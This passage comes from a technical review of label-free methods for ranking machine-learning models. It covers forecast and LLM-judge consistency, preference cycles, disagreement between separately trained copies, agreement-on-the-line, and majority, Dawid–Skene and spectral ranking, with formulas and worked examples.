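This test catches the constant 50% forecaster, because betting against all four of its ranges earns 0.25, a worse score than any real model's. But a forecaster that gave each range 25% without looking at the data would score a perfect zero and rank first by consistency. Its Brier score would be 0.214 whatever the market did, which is close to the worst of the 15.

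The score also depends on how a user asks the questions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so its inconsistency came mostly from stable answers that conflicted with each other rather than from randomness. It became almost perfectly consistent when one prompt asked for all 14 probabilities. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could increase its inconsistency about tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar did not test whether these changes in prompting alter the ranking of models.

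### When developers impose consistency

A developer can make a model's forecasts more consistent without making them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusts a model's forecasts to agree with one another. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks the system used, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, explain why. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest correction that makes the forecasts consistent sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the correction makes the first forecast, which was right, less accurate.

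They tried several corrections on forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search. The table shows the change in Brier score and in violations of the rule that a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one. Negative changes are improvements.

| Correction | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that makes forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
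| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Language model trained to reconcile forecasts | −9.3% | −83% |

Ranking by consistency would put the least accurate system in a tie for first place, above the most accurate. The trained model also read the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, the improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the gain seems to have come from the evidence rather than the logical rules.

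### Judge consistency and Elo ratings

Language models also judge other models' answers, but checking whether a judge gives the same score each time does little to distinguish current judges. In *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, Nguyen and Ghose (2026) had four recent models score summaries five times each. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, each model's agreement with itself was between 0.94 and 0.99, while the average agreement between models was 0.84.

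The consistency score of Ramaswamy and colleagues instead compares a single judge's verdicts across questions, so it does not need a panel of models that rate one another. The researchers had 24 judges choose the better response in each of 2,800 pairs, which came from 140 pairings of 35 models. Ties counted as half a win, and the judges saw each pairing in both orders to offset any preference for the first response. A judge's consistency in a pairing ranges from 0, when the wins are evenly split, to 1, when the same model always wins. Its overall score is the average across pairings.

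The highest score was only 0.257, equivalent to a 75–25 split in every pairing. Even a perfect judge would not reach 1, because weaker models sometimes give the better answer. This kind of consistency is looser than the kind required of forecasts, because a model can win some comparisons and lose others without any logical contradiction.

The wide range of abilities helps to explain why the score's correlation with the judges' own Elo ratings was 0.91 overall but only 0.12 among the strongest. The 24 ratings run from 1008 to 1315, and the ten best judges have much higher ratings and consistency than the rest. A score that was 1 for those ten judges and 0 for the other 14 would have a correlation of 0.86 with the published ratings, even though it could not separate any two judges within either group. Most of a correlation of 0.91 can therefore come from telling strong models from weak ones,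 which a user can often do already.

The most consistent judge was Llama 3.1 405B, whose rating was 52 points below that of the best model, a version of GPT-4o. Selecting it would therefore give a regret of 52 points. Choosing at random among the ten best judges would give an average regret of 50 points, so the consistency score did not reduce the loss. The loss is modest, since a 52-point gap means that the better model would win about 57% of votes.

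Pairings of very unequal models are the most useful for this method. The ten most unequal pairings alone gave a correlation of 0.88. However, Ramaswamy and colleagues chose those pairings using Elo ratings, which come from human votes.

### Preference cycles

For a single judge, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A is a clear contradiction. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, count such cycles, known as circular triads. If a judge compares every pair of $n$ items and item $i$ wins $s_i$ times, the number of circular triads is

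$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}.$$

The coefficient of consistency is $\zeta = 1 - T/T_{\max}$, where $T$ is the number of cycles and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible. Suppose a judge compares five patients in pairs, and they win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 times. In $6 + 1 + 1 = 8$ of the ten groups of three, one patient beats both others, so $T = 10 - 8 = 2$. The maximum for five patients is 5, so $\zeta = 1 - 2/5 = 0.6$.

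A judge without cycles can still be unstable, for example if it puts the patients in a new random order on each run. A judge can also repeat the same cycles on every run and produce the same final ranking. Pokharel and colleagues therefore measured both $\zeta$ and the Kendall correlation between rankings from separate runs. They had three small language models decide which of two people had the more urgent need, using records of homeless households and emergency patients.

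Llama 3 8B had the highest $\zeta$ on all four datasets. Qwen2.5 7B had the most stable rankings on all four, but the lowest $\zeta$ on three of them. The most consistent model is therefore Llama if measured by $\zeta$ and Qwen if measured by ranking stability.

The experiment compared the models' consistency, not their accuracy, so it does not show which was the better judge. In the grading test in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Qwen's grades were closer to human ratings, although Llama repeated its grades more often. The tasks differ too much for this result to show which measure is the better guide.

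In simulations with a known correct order, Pokharel and colleagues found that a higher $\zeta$ was associated with a more accurate ranking. But the simulated judge made most of its mistakes between items of similar rank, so cycles became rarer as the number of items grew. With the real models, the share of groups that formed cycles stayed roughly constant, so the link to accuracy found in the simulations is hard to rely on. A judge can also avoid cycles without being accurate, for example by ranking patients alphabetically.

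*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) combines a cycle test with a test of whether each preference stays stable. It reports that these label-free scores correlate highly with judges' results on two labelled benchmarks, LLMBar and RewardBench2.

### One model as author and evaluator

A model can also contradict itself when it checks its own work. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tests ten models by having them write something with a given property and then judge whether it has that property. In one of the 12 tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. If it picks another option, either the rewriting or the answer was wrong.

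Some tests are easier to pass by luck, so they rescaled the agreement rate $c$ using the rate $c_0$ expected by chance:

$$\frac{c - c_0}{1 - c_0}.$$

A model that agrees with itself on 75% of yes-or-no judgements scores 0.5. On the "none of the above" test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, with standard errors of about 0.15.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes from a doctor-checked list. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. Among models with equal accuracy on medical exam questions, a score 0.2 higher was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. Selecting models by consistency would therefore favour those that repeat more of these mistakes. Within a single model, however, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on that concept.

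This is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from only ten models and one list of mistakes ($p = 0.036$). The link also became much weaker without one test, in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then has to endorse it. Many of the medical triage mistakes were similar, with advice that was broadly right but left out warnings or follow-up steps. A model that readily accepts incomplete answers could therefore score well on the test and make more of these mistakes, so the link may partly reflect leniency.

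## Agreement between separately trained copies of a model

The checks in the last three sections compare answers from one trained model, so they can miss a mistake that the model makes consistently. Another check is to train the model again and compare the two copies' answers. A neural network starts from random weights and sees its training data in a random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. Two runs with different seeds produce copies with the same design and training data but somewhat different answers. The share of unlabelled inputs on which the copies give different answers is their disagreement rate, and under some conditions it is close to their error rate.

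In 2004, Madani and colleagues proposed co-validation, an early form of this approach, to estimate error and choose between models. They showed that disagreement between the copies on an input estimates the variance of the error on that input, which is how much the error depends on the particular training run.

The rate at which two copies disagree can be used to score their shared training recipe but not either copy, because the rate is the same for both. The copies may still differ in quality. When *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only a language model's fine-tuning seed, scores moved about twice as much as the sampling error of a 1,000-question test, which was 3.4 percentage points.

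### Disagreement that matches the error

Two copies that are each wrong 10% of the time could disagree on 0% to 20% of inputs, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the disagreement rate is usually close to 10%. The table shows the paper's results for an image classifier trained on 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, averaged over 100 copies.

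| What differed between the copies | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

When copies share their training data, they disagree with each other slightly less often than they make errors. The two rates are still surprisingly close, since one might expect such copies to make nearly the same mistakes and so rarely disagree.

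To test whether disagreement can rank models, Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of networks, varying the width, depth and batch size between pairs. Kendall's tau between disagreement and error was generally above 0.85. Some of the networks were also trained on artificially altered images, which lowers error a great deal. When networks with and without this extra training were ranked separately, tau fell to around 0.6, which means that disagreement got the order right in about 80% of comparisons.

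### The calibration condition

Jiang and colleagues proved that disagreement equals error when the copies are jointly calibrated. Imagine training a very large number of copies, known as an ensemble, and let $h_k(x)$ be the share of them that give input $x$ the label $k$. The ensemble is calibrated for every class if, for any share $q$,

$$P(Y = k \mid h_k(X) = q) = q,$$

where $Y$ is the correct label. If 90% of the copies call an image diseased, for example, then 90% of such images must really be diseased.

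With two classes, the proof takes a few lines. Take all the inputs to which a share $q$ of the copies give label 0. Two randomly chosen copies disagree if the first answers 0 and the second answers 1, or the reverse, which has probability $2q(1-q)$. Because the ensemble is calibrated, a share $q$ of these inputs really belong to class 0, and a random copy is wrong about each of them with probability $1-q$. The remaining $1-q$ belong to class 1, and a random copy is wrong about each of those with probability $q$. The expected error is therefore

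$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q),$$

the same as the disagreement. Since this is true for every $q$, it is true for the whole dataset. In effect, the correct label behaves like the answer of one more copy, so the copies disagree with it as often as they disagree with each other.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 cell images that fall into two groups.

| Images | Copies that answer "diseased" | Images truly diseased | Disagreement | Error |
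|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 90% | 90% | 18% | 18% |
| 300 | 60% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| All 1,000 | | | 27% | 27% |

Now suppose only 70% of the first group are diseased, while the copies give the same answers as before. The disagreement is still 27%, but the error in the first group is now $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 34\%$, and the overall error is about 38%.

With more than two classes, a weaker condition is enough. It pools the classes, so that overconfidence about one can offset underconfidence about another:

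$$\frac{\sum_k P(Y = k,\ h_k(X) = q)}{\sum_k P(h_k(X) = q)} = q.$$

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) gives a shorter proof for this case. Let $N_q$ be the average number of classes per input that receive a share $q$ of the copies' answers. Two copies both choose a given class of this kind with probability $q^2$, so their agreement is $\sum_q N_q q^2$. A share $q$ of these classes are correct, and a random copy chooses each with probability $q$, so accuracy is $\sum_q (qN_q)q$, which equals the agreement.

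When the condition holds only roughly, the gap between disagreement and error is at most the calibration error, which is the difference between the two sides of the pooled condition at each $q$, weighted by $N_q$ and summed. This limit is loose. In the laboratory example, the calibration error is 0.28 and the actual gap is 0.11. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the calibration error was 0.04 and the gap 0.012 for copies that differed in both data and initial weights, compared with 0.10 and 0.033 for copies that differed only in data order.

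*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) derives the equality differently, by dividing error into variance, which differs between copies, and bias, which the copies share. Disagreement equals the variance, while the error rate is half the sum of the variance and the squared bias, so the two match when the squared bias equals the variance. Since disagreement measures only the variance, a user relies on calibration to infer the squared bias.

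### What survives Kirsch and Gal's objection

Kirsch and Gal object that the argument is circular. Checking whether an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels, and anyone who has those labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the criticism.

A user also cannot safely assume that calibration measured on old data will hold on new data. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 copies of a network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on more CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs. On both test sets, the calibration error grew as they included images on which the copies disagreed more, and it was larger on CINIC-10. The guarantee is therefore weakest on the inputs where the models are most likely to fail.

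The empirical pattern holds up better than its explanation. In the same experiment, error rose almost linearly with disagreement, apart from a roughly constant offset. An offset shared by every candidate model would not change their ranking, but this experiment compared sets of images for one ensemble, so it does not show that different models have the same offset.

Jiang and colleagues also trained networks on one style of image and tested them on others, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to error in all but three cases: from photographs to cartoons, from photographs to sketches, and from sketches to photographs. A user without labels would have had no direct way to identify these exceptions.

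### Agreement-on-the-line

A user who has labels for older, familiar data can correct for such an offset. The method builds on accuracy-on-the-line, a finding by Miller and colleagues. When many models are plotted by their accuracy on familiar data and on new data, the points often lie close to a straight line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that agreement between pairs of models often follows the same line. A user can draw this agreement line without labels by plotting how often each pair agrees on each dataset.

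Both relations are straighter after a probit transform, which applies $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$. Let $A_i$ and $A_i'$ be model $i$'s transformed accuracy on familiar and new data, and let $G_{ij}$ and $G_{ij}'$ be the transformed agreement of models $i$ and $j$. The finding is that, with the same $a$ and $b$,

$$A_i' \approx aA_i + b \quad\text{and}\quad G_{ij}' \approx aG_{ij} + b.$$

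The simpler of the paper's two methods, ALine-S, has five steps:

1. Measure every model's accuracy on labelled familiar data.
2. Measure every pair's agreement on the familiar data and on the unlabelled new data.
3. Apply the probit transform to all these numbers.
4. Fit a straight line to the agreement points, and check that they lie close to it.
5. Use the line to convert each model's familiar accuracy into an estimate for the new data, and reverse the transform.

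For photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line had $a = 0.870$ and $b = -0.239$. A model with 95% accuracy on clear photographs has a transformed accuracy of 1.645. The agreement line converts this to 1.192, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 88.3% in fog. The true accuracy line gives 87.4%.

As long as the slope is positive, ALine-S puts the models in exactly the same order as their accuracy on the familiar data. The agreement line only tells the user whether to trust that order. The other method, ALine-D, can change the order because it also uses each model's own agreement on the new data. For every pair, it writes the equation

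$$\frac{A_i' + A_j'}{2} = G_{ij}' + a\left(\frac{A_i + A_j}{2} - G_{ij}\right)$$

and finds the accuracies $A_i'$ that best fit all the equations together. The term in brackets is the gap between the pair's average accuracy and its agreement on familiar data, which corrects for any tendency of the two models to agree too much or too little. This method needs at least three models.

### When the two lines match

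The table shows five of the datasets that Baek and colleagues tested, most of them with at least 150 networks. $R^2$ measures how closely the points follow a line, where 1 is a perfect fit. The last two columns give the average error of the accuracy estimates in percentage points, first for ALine-D and then for raw agreement used directly as the estimate.

| New data | Accuracy slope ($R^2$) | Agreement slope ($R^2$) | ALine-D error | Raw agreement error |
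|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected ImageNet photographs | 0.95 (0.997) | 0.97 (0.993) | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with fog | 0.83 (0.995) | 0.87 (0.996) | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images from other times and regions | 0.95 (0.998) | 0.95 (0.995) | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 0.70 (0.738) | 0.41 (0.424) | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 0.37 (0.263) | 0.38 (0.226) | 5.5 | 6.8 |

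On the last two datasets, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line closely. Users can measure agreement without labels, so a poor fit there can warn them that accuracy may not follow a line either. Most other label-free scores have no such check.

The relation held between networks of different designs, and even between versions of one network saved at different points in training. It did not hold for random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers or other non-neural models. Their accuracy points still followed a line, but their agreement points often followed a different one. Baek and colleagues offer no theory for why neural networks differ, so the evidence for the method is how often it has worked.

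Agreement-based estimates can be far off even when the fit is fairly good. In a later test on CIFAR-100 photographs with glass-like blur, *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found an $R^2$ of 0.93 for agreement, but the ALine-D estimates were off by an average of 66% of the true accuracy, compared with 25% for the confidence threshold of Garg and colleagues. The paper recommends agreement-based estimates only when $R^2$ is above 0.95. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) also warns that models trained on uncurated text embeddings (numerical representations of text) can give spurious predictions of performance on changed data.

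### Copies fine-tuned from one foundation model

Few users train large models from scratch. They usually take a foundation model, which a developer has already trained on very broad data, and fine-tune it briefly. Copies made this way start out almost identical and may repeat each other's mistakes. If they do, they agree too often on new data, and the agreement line overestimates their accuracy.

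The 2024 paper tested three ways to make fine-tuned copies differ: starting the head (the final layer, which turns the model's features into an answer) from different random weights, shuffling the training data, and giving each copy its own random 10% of the data. The table shows the average error of the ALine-D estimates as a percentage of true performance.

| Source of difference | Corrupted photographs | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
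|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Shuffled data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Different 10% samples | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Random heads gave the best estimates on all four tasks, by the widest margin with photographs. With photographs, the researchers trained only the foundation model's head, so the copies could differ only there. For networks trained from scratch, all three sources of difference worked.

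Models that write out their answers were an exception. With GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, all three sources gave usable estimates. On the Amazon questions, shuffled data did slightly better than random initial weights, with an error of 12.1% against 13.9%. These models have no separate head, so the weights randomised were the small set added for fine-tuning. The paper suggests that writing freely allows so many possible answers that the copies differ enough even without random initial weights.

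### A test on 29 datasets

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared agreement-on-the-line with nine other label-free methods, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. It tested model selection directly by measuring the Spearman correlation between the models' predicted and true rankings on each dataset. For agreement-on-the-line, the median correlation was 0.81, and the correlation was above 0.7 on 20 datasets, more than for any other method. The table compares some of the best and worst results for agreement-on-the-line with those for confidence thresholds and for invariance to small changes in the image.

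| New data | Agreement | Confidence threshold | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Cell images from other experimental batches | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.54 |
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to fool a model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill | −0.53 | 0.05 | −0.79 |
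| Tissue images from other hospitals | −0.64 | 0.30 | −0.51 |

Agreement ranked models almost perfectly on one set of microscope images but tended to reverse the order on another set, which showed tissue. A laboratory therefore can't predict whether the method will work from the general kind of data alone. Baek and colleagues' poor line fit on the tissue images would have been a warning.

Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence about particular groups explains some of the worst results. For example, models trained to recognise blond hair learned to associate it with women and confidently labelled blond men as not blond. Copies that learn the same shortcut will agree on the wrong answer. On the blond-hair dataset, the correlation for agreement was only 0.16.

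*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) similarly criticises agreement and confidence methods for taking all their evidence from the models under evaluation. It adds a separate foundation model as a reference.

### Models available only through an interface

A user who can access a language model only through a website or API cannot retrain it with a new seed. However, Jiang and colleagues point out that their theorem also covers a single model that gives probabilities. If the model is calibrated, two answers sampled from it disagree as often as one sampled answer is wrong, so the self-agreement described earlier estimates its accuracy.

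Commercial chatbots are poor candidates for this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from several families and grouped their sampled answers by meaning. Models trained only to predict text were well calibrated, even the small ones. Further training to turn them into assistants could break that calibration, and so could asking for step-by-step reasoning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also notes, citing earlier work, that this further training harms calibration.

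Calibration can fail in either direction. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, models that reasoned step by step often gave the correct answer more frequently than any other answer, but not by much. Suppose that on each question, a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time and its wrong answers vary widely. One sampled answer is wrong 40% of the time, but two samples disagree about 64% of the time, so disagreement would overstate the model's error.

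Even users who could retrain a language model might find its copies too similar for disagreement to reveal their errors. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that late in training, copies of larger models became more similar again in their predictions, while copies of the smallest models never did. If this similarity extends to wrong answers, ranking models by disagreement would make large models look more accurate than they are relative to small ones.

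Agreement-on-the-line needs only the models' answers and a labelled dataset from a related task, so a user can try it on hosted models. The 2024 paper found that the relation held for language models fine-tuned on the same task, even across different foundation models. But when saved versions of one language model, OLMo 7B, were tested without fine-tuning, their performance on familiar data was only weakly related to their performance on new data. Most people use hosted models without fine-tuning, so they should check how well the line fits before relying on it.

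## Ranking models by their agreement with other models

Candidate models from different developers usually differ in design and training data, so they should share fewer mistakes than copies of one network. Several ranking methods rely on this difference and use the other candidates' answers in place of an answer key.

### Matching the majority

The simplest method takes the most common answer to each question as the right one and scores each model by how often it gives that answer. Let $a$ be a model's true accuracy, $r$ the share of questions it gets right while the majority is wrong, and $w$ the share on which it gives the majority's wrong answer. Then

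$$\text{score} = a - r + w.$$

In an invented example, the majority answer is right on 80 of 100 questions. On the other 20, a model's agreement score rises if it gives the same wrong answer as the majority and falls if it alone is right.

| Model | Right, majority right | Right, majority wrong | Gives the majority's wrong answer | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 15 | 3 | 93% | 81% |
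| B | 76 | 2 | 18 | 78% | 94% |

Model B ranks higher although it is 15 points less accurate. Even a perfect model would have an agreement score of only 80%. The method is therefore most likely to fail when one candidate is far better than the rest, which is also when the choice matters most.

If the majority is nearly always right, $r$ and $w$ are small and the ranking is good. *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated models answering multiple-choice questions. It compared the resulting rankings with the true ones using rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top places. The overlap was 0.98 when the best model was 90% accurate and 0.67 when it was 30% accurate.

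### Voting in groups of three

Counting identical answers doesn't work for summaries or essays, because no two models write the same text. Dhurandhar and colleagues instead compare models in groups of three. Each model in turn judges the other two and votes against the one whose answers are less like its own. The idea is that an expert and a competent amateur can both recognise a novice. In the paper's example, three models get four, three and two of five questions right. The weakest model matches the best on two answers and the middle model on one. The best and middle models match each other more often than that, so both vote against the weakest.

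The faster of the paper's two methods builds a full ranking from such votes:

1. Take three models and remove the one that both of the others vote against. If the votes are split, remove the newest.
2. Add another model to the remaining two and vote again, until every model has had a turn. The last two left are the top two.
3. Set those two aside and repeat with the rest to find the next two, and so on.
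4. Pick the winner at random from the top two, and use it as the judge to order each later pair.

The random pick in step 4 is awkward for someone who wants only the best model, though the paper notes that the last vote could be used instead. The slower method runs every possible group of three models, or 9,880 groups for 40 models. Every model starts with the same reputation. Its new reputation is the share of rivals it beats when each judge's vote is weighted by that judge's reputation, and the calculation repeats until the reputations settle.

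The vote is certain to remove the worst model if that model makes enough mistakes. Let the error rates be $e_i$ and $e_j$ for the two better models and $e_k$ for the worst. The better two are both right on at least $1 - e_i - e_j$ of the questions, so they agree at least that often. The worst model can match either of them where it is right, a share $1 - e_k$, and where the two make the same mistake, a share of at most $m$. The better two therefore agree with each other more than with the worst whenever

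$$e_k > e_i + e_j + m.$$

The worst model must make more mistakes than the other two combined. If the better two are wrong 10% and 20% of the time, the third must be wrong more than 30% of the time, even if no models share mistakes.

Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that the faster method ranks the models correctly, apart from the order of the top two, if this condition holds for every group of three. This is a very strong requirement, because each model's error rate must exceed the sum of the error rates of the two models ranked just above it, so the rates must grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers. If the top two models have error rates of 1% and 2%, the next eight must exceed 3%, 5%, 8%, 13%, 21%, 34%, 55% and 89%, and an eleventh would have to exceed 144%, which is impossible.

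The guarantee's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the experiments covered settings well outside them. The table shows results for 40 language models that summarised 3,000 news articles from each of two collections. The judges compared summaries by their shared two-word sequences. Top-five precision, which also runs from 0 to 1, measures how well a method finds the five best models.

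| Method | CNN/Daily Mail overlap | Top-five precision | XSum overlap | Top-five precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every group of three | 0.889 | 0.782 | 0.879 | 0.761 |
| Faster method | 0.885 | 0.746 | 0.871 | 0.731 |
| Most common word pairs | 0.805 | 0.460 | 0.788 | 0.371 |

The method in the last row is roughly equivalent to majority scoring, because it treats the most common two-word sequences in all the summaries as the right answer. The true ranking also came from comparing each summary with a reference text, so a model that writes in a typical style may do well in both rankings whether or not its summaries are accurate.

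In a smaller test with ten models, the group votes had an overlap of about 0.84 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for Prometheus-2, a language model built to judge others. None of the methods had a top-three precision above 0.30, so all of them were poor at finding the best models.

On simulated multiple-choice questions, the group votes did no better than majority scoring unless the comparisons between answers were noisy. All the methods did very badly when there were few possible answers, but the best of the 25 models in that experiment was only 50% accurate. On yes-or-no questions, a panel with such low accuracy is below the point at which agreement starts to rank models backwards.

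### Estimating answers and error rates together

Majority scoring gives a poor model's vote the same weight as a good one's. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method that learns the weights from the answers themselves. As Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, describe it, the method alternates between guessing the answers and estimating the error rates:

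1. Guess the answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as an answer key and calculate each model's error rates.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to models with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

For yes-or-no questions, a model that is right with probability $p$, whether the true answer is yes or no, gets a weight of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Models with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 get weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. If the two weaker models disagree with the best one, they outvote it by 2.23 to 2.20.

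Suppose these three models make independent mistakes and the correct answer is yes half the time. They match the majority on 89%, 85% and 77% of the questions, so those are the first estimates of their accuracies. The next round gives 88%, 82% and 72%, and further rounds slowly approach the true accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

The method can also settle on a poor solution that no small change would improve, often depending on the starting guess. Parisi and colleagues simulated a panel in which a third of the classifiers worked towards a false set of answers. When the method started from a majority vote, its final answers sometimes had low accuracy.

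Detailed rating scales create another problem because the method has to estimate many probabilities from the same data, 20 for each judge on a five-point scale. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) tested the method with panels of five language models that rated summaries, chatbot replies and translations. On all three tasks, the Dawid–Skene scores correlated less well with human ratings than a plain average did when there were 50 items (0.420 against 0.441 on translations, for example), but slightly better with the full datasets of 360 to 19,725 items.

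Ahn's own method, AGORA, uses the fact that a rating of 4 lies between 3 and 5, so it needs only five numbers per judge. It beat the plain average on every task, but by at most 0.03 in correlation. These correlations measure how well the combined scores order the items, not how well the method orders the judges. They suggest that learning which judges to trust improves only a little on a simple average.

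### What three agreement rates reveal

With three models and yes-or-no questions, a user can work out the accuracies by hand. Suppose that half the correct answers are yes, that each model is equally accurate on both halves, and that the models satisfy conditional independence. With two possible answers, the earlier formula for the agreement of two independent models becomes

$$\text{agreement}_{12} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

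Let $c_{12} = 2 \times \text{agreement}_{12} - 1$, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Multiplying out gives

$$c_{12} = 4p_1p_2 - 2p_1 - 2p_2 + 1 = (2p_1-1)(2p_2-1).$$

The other two pairs have the same form. Multiplying $c_{12}$ by $c_{13}$ and dividing by $c_{23}$ cancels models 2 and 3 and leaves

$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

Accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 produce agreement rates of 0.74 for models 1 and 2, 0.66 for models 1 and 3, and 0.62 for models 2 and 3. The corresponding values of $c$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For model 1, the formula gives $0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$. Its square root is $2p_1 - 1 = 0.8$, so $p_1 = 0.9$. The same calculation recovers 0.8 and 0.7 for models 2 and 3.

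Now suppose that models 2 and 3 share some mistakes, perhaps because they had the same training data, and so agree on 82% of the questions instead of 62%. Their accuracies and their agreement with model 1 stay the same.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Estimate, independent mistakes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Match with majority, independent mistakes | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
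| Estimate, shared mistakes | 0.745 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Match with majority, shared mistakes | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The best model ranks last, and choosing model 2 instead gives a selection regret of 0.10. No one could detect this error from the data, because models with accuracies of 0.745, 0.99 and 0.83 and independent mistakes would produce exactly the same three agreement rates.

A small increase in the mistakes that models 2 and 3 share can move model 2 above model 1. Dividing the formula for model 1 by the one for model 2 leaves $(c_{13}/c_{23})^2$, so model 1 ranks above model 2 only if it agrees with model 3 more often than model 2 does. Models 1 and 3 agree on 66% of the questions. If the mistakes of models 2 and 3 were independent, both would be wrong on 6% of the questions. Once both are wrong on more than 8%, they agree more often than models 1 and 3 do.

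With three models and two possible answers, the formula, the group vote and majority scoring all rank the models in the same order. Models 1 and 3 agree when all three agree or when model 2 gives a different answer from the other two. So whichever of models 1 and 2 agrees less with model 3 is also in the minority more often. The formula also estimates accuracy, but it cannot correct a ranking that majority scoring gets wrong. A more elaborate method can correct it only with more models or more possible answers.

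### Label swapping

The formula gives the square of $2p_1 - 1$, so it doesn't determine whether $2p_1 - 1$ is positive or negative. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 produce the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, because swapping yes and no in the answer key makes every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right. The swap also reverses the ranking. This is a case of the general problem that different answer keys can fit the same set of answers.

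Parisi and colleagues resolve it by assuming that most of the models are better than chance. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, similarly assume that a single language model checking answers accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The smallest of their seven models barely met this condition on one test, accepting about 88% of the right answers and 79% of the wrong ones. The assumption is usually safe for ordinary questions but riskier for a set of trick questions, where most models may make the same mistake.

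### Spectral ranking of larger panels

Parisi and colleagues extend the three-model calculation to any number of models. They code yes as 1 and no as −1 and calculate each pair's covariance, which measures whether two models say yes to the same questions more often than their overall rates of yes would produce. If the models make independent mistakes, the covariance of models $i$ and $j$ is

$$q_{ij} = (1-b^2)(2\pi_i - 1)(2\pi_j - 1),$$

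where $b$ is the share of questions whose answer is yes minus the share whose answer is no. The balanced accuracy $\pi_i$ is the average of a model's accuracy on the yes questions and its accuracy on the no questions.

Each covariance is the product of one number for each model in the pair and the factor $1-b^2$, which all pairs share. The diagonal of the covariance table does not fit this pattern, so the method first replaces it with values inferred from the other entries. The table's leading eigenvector (the list of numbers that best reproduces the table when multiplied in pairs) is then proportional to $2\pi_i - 1$, and sorting its entries ranks the models.

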